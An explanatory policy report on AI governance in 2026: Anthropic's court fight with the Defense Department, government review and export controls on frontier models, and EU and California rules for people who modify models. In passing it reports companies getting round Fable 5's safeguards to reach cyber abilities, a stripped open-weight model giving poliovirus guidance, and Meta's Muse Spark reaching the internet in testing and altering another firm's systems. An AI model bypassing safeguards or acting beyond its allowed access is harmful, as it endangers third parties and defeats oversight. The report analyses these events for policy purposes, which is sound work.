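- Courts can review some surveillance in secret and hear some public lawsuits, though the *Clapper* decision makes it hard to find a plaintiff with a right to sue.

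Other democracies have some stronger safeguards. In Britain, both a minister and a judicial commissioner must normally approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let a man challenge a secret surveillance system without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. These safeguards would apply to a government that used AI to analyse what it intercepted, although they were not written for AI.

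### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies AI to a secret government programme may be the only outsider that knows about it. In 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested whether a supplier can also limit what a government does.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the defence department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Among other restrictions, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the others but kept these two.

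The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the positions of Anthropic and the Defence Department. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for combat without human control, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It said it did not want to approve individual operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception.

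The department's argument has merit, despite the insults that came with it. Elected leaders and the officers they appoint normally decide whether to go ahead with a lawful use, and Anthropic isn't accountable to the people affected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed. The best reply is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date, and that a supplier may know better than a general what its model gets wrong. That is a reason to listen to the supplier, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

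The government did much more than choose another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. On 5 March it ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

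### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it publicly, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under the statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

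The government had little evidence for calling Anthropic a risk. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found that the company had no access to the model once the department had installed it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the department could choose whatever supplier it liked.

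The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges thought a limited financial risk to one company mattered less than judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

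The statute in that case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

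The courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model already in the department's hands, and that the department could test each model before using it. The majority in Washington worried about what Anthropic could build into a model before delivery, and feared that a defence system might "fail to engage". Both points can be valid, because testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal, but nobody can test a general-purpose model in every situation that might arise in a war.

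Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national-security threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the majority's reading could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had announced no decision by the end of that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court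 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott.

### How far a supplier can check a state

The lawsuit made public the negotiators' emails and the department's reasoning, neither of which would have appeared in an inventory. The dispute also matters to every other supplier, because a memorandum Hegseth issued in January requires an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

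Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it could not have told anyone whether the department kept to the two limits. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual. The company cannot see the department's prompts or enforce its own terms by technical means. The government version of Claude records risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to them.

A government can also replace a supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Refusing can be expensive too. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect. A smaller company might have given in before anyone heard about the disagreement.

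Suppliers may soon have less freedom to tell Congress what they know. On 20 November Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before answering congressional inquiries, and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be suspended from future federal work. The White House says it is protecting the confidentiality of executive deliberations from legislators who harass private companies. Presidents of both parties have claimed such confidentiality, and courts do not always accept the claim.

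Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate agencies' AI surveillance tools once they control Congress. A contractor that receives a subpoena might then have to choose between defying Congress and losing its largest customer.

### Forethought's proposals

Legislators could instead write the limits into law and give public bodies the means to enforce them. In July 2026, Forethought published proposals for doing this, four of which directly concern oversight.

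One proposal is to log government AI use comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Agencies cannot lawfully destroy federal records at will, so this would conflict with contracts under which nobody records what officials asked a model to do. The logs would also help investigators years later, after a change of government. The public could request them, though agencies could still withhold classified ones.

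Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the court that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance. The proposal's weak points are who decides what counts as suspicious and who runs the software. An agency that controlled both could set the software to miss its own misconduct. Software that flagged everything would send the outside body more false alarms than it could handle.

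The third proposal is to let whistleblowers in national-security jobs speak to Congress more easily. An intelligence employee with an urgent complaint generally has to take it to an inspector general and follow the agency's instructions before contacting the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it urgent and credible. A direct route to Congress would make it harder for officials to withhold such complaints.

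Finally, GAO would get more capacity to audit national-security uses of AI. More auditors would help, but GAO has long struggled to get access to intelligence agencies, so Congress would probably also need to strengthen GAO's legal right to that access.

Forethought thinks these changes are achievable because Congress can attach them to the defence and intelligence bills it passes every year. It also suggests limiting how governments use AI, for example by requiring several people to authorise certain autonomous weapons, capping how much autonomous force one person can command, and training government AI systems to follow the law as well as instructions. These limits could work even if nobody read the logs until later. But someone would have to decide which laws a system should apply and what it should do when lawyers disagree, and Forethought leaves both questions open.

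### The case for secrecy and speed

Governments have good reasons to keep some uses of AI secret. If a tax authority published the patterns it uses to detect fraud, fraudsters would avoid them. An enemy who knew which model helped to choose targets could study that model's mistakes and disguise its vehicles to exploit them. Even an internal log can be dangerous, because foreign spies would want a complete record of what military officers asked an AI system.

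These are mostly reasons to hide details from the public rather than from a judge or auditor with security clearance. Each extra person with access makes a leak more likely, but governments already accept that risk with the thousands of officials and contractors who work on secret programmes. Secrecy also becomes less valuable over time, so a government could publish some records after a fixed number of years.

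The harder objection is that reviews cause delay. The department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for Top Secret work, and open-weight models now match closed ones within months, so another long review could leave an army using outdated tools against an enemy without these rules. Forethought takes this objection seriously and prefers safeguards that have little effect on capability or speed.

Some safeguards are much more burdensome than others. Logging happens while a system works and need not slow its decisions. Requiring two people to approve each action could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack, but it would do little harm in a programme that searches a country's records on its own citizens, where an hour's delay rarely matters and the potential for abuse is high. A blanket exemption for national security would apply equally to both cases despite these differences.

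### How these duties compare with those of companies

The table compares the main duties on large AI companies with those on public bodies.

| Duty | Large AI companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it | California, New York and, from 2028, Illinois | None; US agencies publish plans for complying with OMB's rules |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Required in all three states | None |
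| Report serious incidents to an outside body | Required in all three states and the EU | US agencies report computer-security incidents; EU bodies will report incidents with high-risk systems |
| Undergo a yearly outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 | None specific to AI; state auditors choose what to examine |
| List individual uses of AI | No general duty | US inventories, UK register, EU database from December 2027 |
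| Assess effects on people's rights before use | In the EU, mainly for public services, credit and insurance | EU high-risk uses from December 2027; US high-impact uses |
| Answer requests for records from anyone | None | Freedom-of-information law, with exemptions |

Incident reporting would be the easiest missing duty to add for governments. American agencies must tell Congress about a major computer-security incident within seven days, but no equivalent rule covers AI failures that aren't security breaches, such as a model wrongly stopping thousands of people's benefits. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents, which again puts the duty on the company. The supplier may not know about an incident if, like Anthropic, it cannot see how the department uses its model.

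Companies rarely have to disclose where they use AI. An employer that uses a model to reject job applicants does not have to list it in a national register, while a British government department that did the same would probably have to publish a record. One defense of this difference is that people can often avoid a company but cannot choose a different tax office or police force. The same reasoning would justify the strictest duties for government activities that nobody can opt out of, yet these include the military and intelligence work that the public rules exempt.

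## Government review of models before release

A government that reviews models before release has a lot of power over a supplier like Anthropic, which has little power over what the government does with its model. The government can delay a model that cost billions to develop, study it before any customer does, and influence which customers get it first. A company that will need the same officials' approval for its next model has good reason to please them, even on matters that have nothing to do with safety.

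The reviewer therefore needs to be transparent too. If it publishes its criteria, a company can tell whether it has met them, and outsiders can tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Otherwise, outsiders can't distinguish a delay over a dangerous flaw from a delay to punish a critic or help a rival. This is a realistic worry in the United States. In August 2026 Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, although an appeals court rejected the free-speech claim in the related case. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced that summer's model reviews, but the published record isn't detailed enough to rule it out.

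### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The official text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

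1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

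The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than a month. The delay is meant to help defenders. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not qualify.

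Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the review scheme authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for permission to release a model. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the power to control exports, so the order did not remove other ways of stopping a release. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right to sue over how officials apply it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the NSA's role a significant choice and warns that companies could come to feel they must follow the voluntary scheme. The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds software flaws is useful to it. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives but leaves the details to a later framework.

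### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power to restrict two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, for general use. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

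On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company couldn't reliably check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

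The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

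Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it did describe its tests. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence when the ban began.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this built on existing cooperation, but Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse after losing its best products for almost three weeks.

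Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the directive in court. Commerce seems likely to have acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If so, Anthropic could not have used the usual law for challenging a federal agency's decisions, though it could still have raised constitutional claims. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

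### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

The government stepped in earlier with OpenAI's next model. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

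OpenAI confirmed most of this the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part, which is weaker than letting officials approve them. Quartz (2026) nevertheless described the result as a "government-curated access list" and noted that it went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. Whether officials approved the partners or were only told about them matters because a government that chooses a company's first customers can also give those customers an advantage over their competitors.

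OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The White House then cleared the launch, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

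Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Unless OpenAI or the government publishes those changes, outsiders cannot judge how much safer they made the model.

Some of Trump's allies disliked these interventions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against departing from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had set out a year earlier.

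### The August framework

The June order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the review framework had been finished on time but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself, so many people had expected to read it. The official said the administration did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

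Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Most of what the public knows about that meeting comes from unnamed sources. Three of them told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Others told Bloomberg that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing, according to The Straits Times (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

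| Dates in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The full text of the executive order | Not needed |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's accounts of the restrictions and their lifting | An official's confirmation that Commerce sent the letter |
| 25 June to 9 July | OpenAI's statement that it limited the preview at the government's request | Which offices asked, and that the partners needed government approval |
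| 3 and 4 August | The White House's statement that the framework was complete | The plan to keep it private, and the exemption for open-weight models |

Keeping the review framework secret probably hurts small developers most. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that were not briefed may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its launches around them, but a start-up might finish a model before learning that the government wants a month to test it.

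### Is it a licensing system?

If a company cannot safely release a product until officials agree, it needs a licence in practice. ARI argues that the two interventions in June had already created a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The argument is strongest for Fable 5, because the government ordered Anthropic to restrict it and later gave permission to restore it. OpenAI received only a request, but the request came two weeks after the government had shown that it could restrict a company's best model. For this reason, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review "voluntary in name only". If the review is in effect a licence, its criteria are unpublished, because the threshold is classified and the framework is private.

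The administration can point out that its own order rejects mandatory licensing and that GPT-5.6 was delayed for less than two weeks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a "flexible" scheme for industry and government to share information. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was adopted. The administration has kept to voluntary measures since then, including the White House accord. Its signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

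Cairncross is right that a law listing specific hacking tests would soon be out of date. Officials also have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. But neither is a reason for the government not to publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what the government may do with the model and how a company can appeal. Those rules would not go out of date each time someone released a better model.

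### Who should be able to block a release

Several proposals would replace this arrangement with a power set out in law. They differ mainly in whether officials or a judge would decide.

The Senate draft comes from talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that cites two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

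Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. Baker Botts explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report an imminent risk of this kind to it within 72 hours.

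ARI's conditions are mandatory government standards, a public evaluation before release, and a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to restrict or stop a model that breaks the standards or poses a substantial risk to public safety. ARI has not chosen a court or agency.

| Approach | Who decides | On what standard | What appeal | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The NSA director designates models; Commerce can use export controls | A classified threshold for cyber ability; national security for export controls | The order gives no right to sue; limited court review of export controls | In use since the summer |
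| Senate draft | The government | Whether it judges the model unsafe | The company can go to federal court afterwards | Under negotiation, with no agreed final bill |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk above set levels of damage or casualties | A judge hears the case before any ban | An early draft shared privately with members of Congress |
| ARI's conditions | A government authority | Published standards or substantial risk to public safety | A fair procedure, with no court named | A list of conditions, not a bill |

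Anthropic's approach gives developers the most protection from a repeat of what happened in June, and Anthropic, as a developer, would benefit from that protection. Involving a judge would make it harder for officials to act on four pages of weak evidence, as they did when they declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. But the government might have to prove its case within days about a model it had only begun to understand. The Senate draft would let officials act faster, but a company whose model was wrongly blocked could lose weeks of sales before a court ruled. One compromise would be to let officials impose a short delay and require a judge's approval to extend it.

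Bloomberg reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a different approach, an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would have a significant say in the reviews. Their involvement could bring in more technical expertise, but it conflicts with ARI's condition that developers must not set their own standards.

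None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Thune was still working on his bill in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), and AP reported in early December that legislators had not agreed on a final version. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's negotiations. Roll Call noted before the midterms that a Democratic win in the Senate could make her chair again. She released principles for federal safety standards and continuous testing, but without bill text.

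### Whether to exempt open-weight models

Cantwell's standards would also cover open-source models. The usual argument for exempting open-weight models from review is that anyone can remove their safeguards after release. MacCarthy describes a test in which a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed answered when Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, said he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. If a government had approved the original version because it refused such requests, that approval would have offered little protection.

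But this objection applies only to tests of safeguards. A reviewer can also measure what a model can do with its refusals switched off, and that result remains useful whatever people later do to the safeguards. The result is a minimum, because fine-tuning can also add abilities. This test is more urgent for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw open weights after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

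MacCarthy's best example involves two versions of Meta's Muse Spark model. During testing, the closed version, 1.1, got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, 1.2. Under the reported exemption, version 1.2 would avoid review because its weights would be public, even though publishing them means Meta gives up control of the model.

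MacCarthy also argues that people can remove the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning the models. This argument is less convincing, because a closed model's developer can still catch some of the people who try.

The harder problem is what to do when an open-weight model fails review. A closed developer can add a filter or limit access, but an open developer may have to keep the weights private, and courts might treat an order to do so as a restriction on speech. The US government also cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China. A voluntary review would probably attract few Chinese developers, since they would have to give an American intelligence agency their unreleased models. The exemption therefore matters mostly for American developers such as Meta.

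Both sides have commercial interests. MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign led by the Little Tech Association and Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models. Amodei wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, and his company, Anthropic, competes with models that anyone can download for free.

The government could test American open-weight models before release without the power to block them. A month's notice of a model's capabilities would give software companies time to fix the flaws it finds, which is the purpose of the June order. CAISI already examines some open-weight models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers have the weights too.

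## What current rules ask of people who modify or publish models

Suppose three people download the same open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. A home user runs it unchanged on a personal computer. A publisher fine-tunes it and uploads the new version for free download. A seller builds a paid service on it, such as a customer-service chatbot for small firms. All three are far below the thresholds in the American frontier laws, so any obligations they have come from lesser rules and ordinary law.

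| Person | EU AI Act | California's AI Transparency Act | Ordinary law after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home user | No duties for purely personal use | None | Criminal law, negligence |
| Publisher | Usually none for the model itself | Hidden labels and a verification tool, if the model makes images, video or audio | Criminal law, mostly if they meant to help a crime; negligence |
| Seller | Must make sure people know they are dealing with AI; more for high-risk uses | The same as for a publisher | Criminal law, negligence, product liability |

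### Personal use and open source in the EU

The home user is the simplest case. Article 2(10) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts people from the obligations of deployers (anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority) when they use a system in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption ends when the home user starts using the model for paid work, and it doesn't cover supplying a model to other people.

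Article 2(12) contains a separate exception for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. A system is a model plus the software through which people use it. The exception doesn't apply to high-risk systems, to practices that Article 5 bans, or to systems covered by Article 50, which requires that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine and that synthetic media be marked. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception surprisingly limited. Nearly all the Act's duties for systems fall within these three categories, so the exception removes few of them. For example, someone who publishes a free and open-source chatbot app must still make sure its users know they are talking to a machine.

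Article 53(2), which covers general-purpose models rather than systems, exempts the provider of an open-source model from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must let anyone use, change and share the model, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For this reason, inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the open-source exclusion as "largely formal". A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or if the model poses systemic risk.

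The seller benefits little from any of this. The service is a commercial system, so its users must know that they are dealing with AI. If the seller adapts it to rank job applicants, the much stricter rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

### The one-third rule

A publisher who fine-tunes someone else's model has duties under Article 53 only if the fine-tuning makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case, but they will generally presume a significant change if the modification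 used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* reassures modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The Commission's guidelines will guide enforcement but are not binding, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) points out. A court could therefore decide that a smaller modification was also significant.

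The formula for training compute, C = 6ND, shows how far an ordinary fine-tune is from this line. Suppose the original developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the publisher fine-tunes all of it on 100 million tokens, which is about as much text as 750 novels:

Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

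Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold, one third of the original model's training compute, is 50,000 times what the fine-tune uses. A graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tune in about 13 hours but would need 76 years to reach the threshold. Each token takes the same compute in both runs, so the number of parameters cancels out. A publisher doing a full fine-tune therefore reaches the threshold by training on a third as much text as the original developer did, which here would be 5 trillion tokens.

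Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot find or estimate it, the Commission instead uses one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times the compute in the example.

Someone whose modification crosses this threshold takes on duties that depend on the original model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission.

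### What a share of compute misses

The rule makes sense for deciding who has to write documentation. A person who trains a model on another 100 million tokens, after the original developer trained it on 15 trillion, has little to document, and the original developer knows far more about the model. But the rule is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become.

The best evidence comes from *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a peer-reviewed article by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. It cites research on improvements that people can make to a finished model. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some improvements, such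 as connecting the model to better tools, involve no training, so a rule based on training compute doesn't count them.

A modification can also raise the risk without making the model more capable. Journalists who tested open models in 2026 found the safeguards easy to remove. Removing them leaves the model's knowledge mostly unchanged but lets more people use the dangerous part of it.

The one-third threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model, so people can use more compute to modify a model that took more to train without becoming providers. The models that took the most compute are often the ones that could do the most harm. For Kimi K2.5, the threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than two and a half times the compute used to train the entire 8-billion-parameter model.

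Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), gives a more general explanation. Compute is useful to regulators when few actors can train powerful models, when the size of a training run predicts what a model can do, and when training needs large, visible data centres. None of these conditions holds for a 13-hour fine-tune at home. Testing each modified model instead could easily cost more than the fine-tuning did.

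### California's labels for AI-generated media

California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with fake images, video and audio rather than catastrophic risk, now comes much closer to regulating hobbyists. It originally covered only providers of systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the act now covers any person who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

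A publisher who uploads a fine-tuned image model therefore seems to have two main duties. The model's output must carry a hidden label that identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The publisher must also offer a free tool for checking those labels, but can use a suitable one made by someone else. Neither duty applies to publishers of text-only models. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, written before Newsom signed SB 1000, gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation per day, which a company could afford but a student could not.

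The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a developer's analysis of the August draft, points out that this is impossible with open weights, because anyone who has the model can delete the step that adds the label. The law requires labels only where they are technically feasible. Either that clause excuses open-weight models, or nobody can lawfully publish an open image model in California. The final version kept both the permanence requirement and the feasibility clause, so a hobbyist still has to guess which reading a court would choose. From January 2027, sites that host models may no longer knowingly offer systems that lack the labels (Mayer Brown, 2025), so they will have to make a similar judgement.

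### How open-source developers changed two California bills

Open-source developers did win a change to another part of SB 1000. The 2024 act required providers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had modified a system so that it no longer added labels. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in objecting. Open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so people can build on the code without fear of losing it. The coalition wanted providers only to tell users about good practice in their documentation.

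The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a charity that supports free software, disagreed. It wrote that none of the companies had released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence. It also argued that the provisions didn't conflict with such licences, and that even the strictest licences already deal with situations like this.

Legislators settled on a procedure that doesn't depend on revoking anything:

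1. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the labelling rules has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.
2. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report back.
3. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports having done neither, the provider tells the state's attorney general.

Providers don't have to monitor what licensees do. Someone who uploads a model for anonymous users will rarely know of a violation by an identifiable person, so this part of the law requires almost nothing of them.

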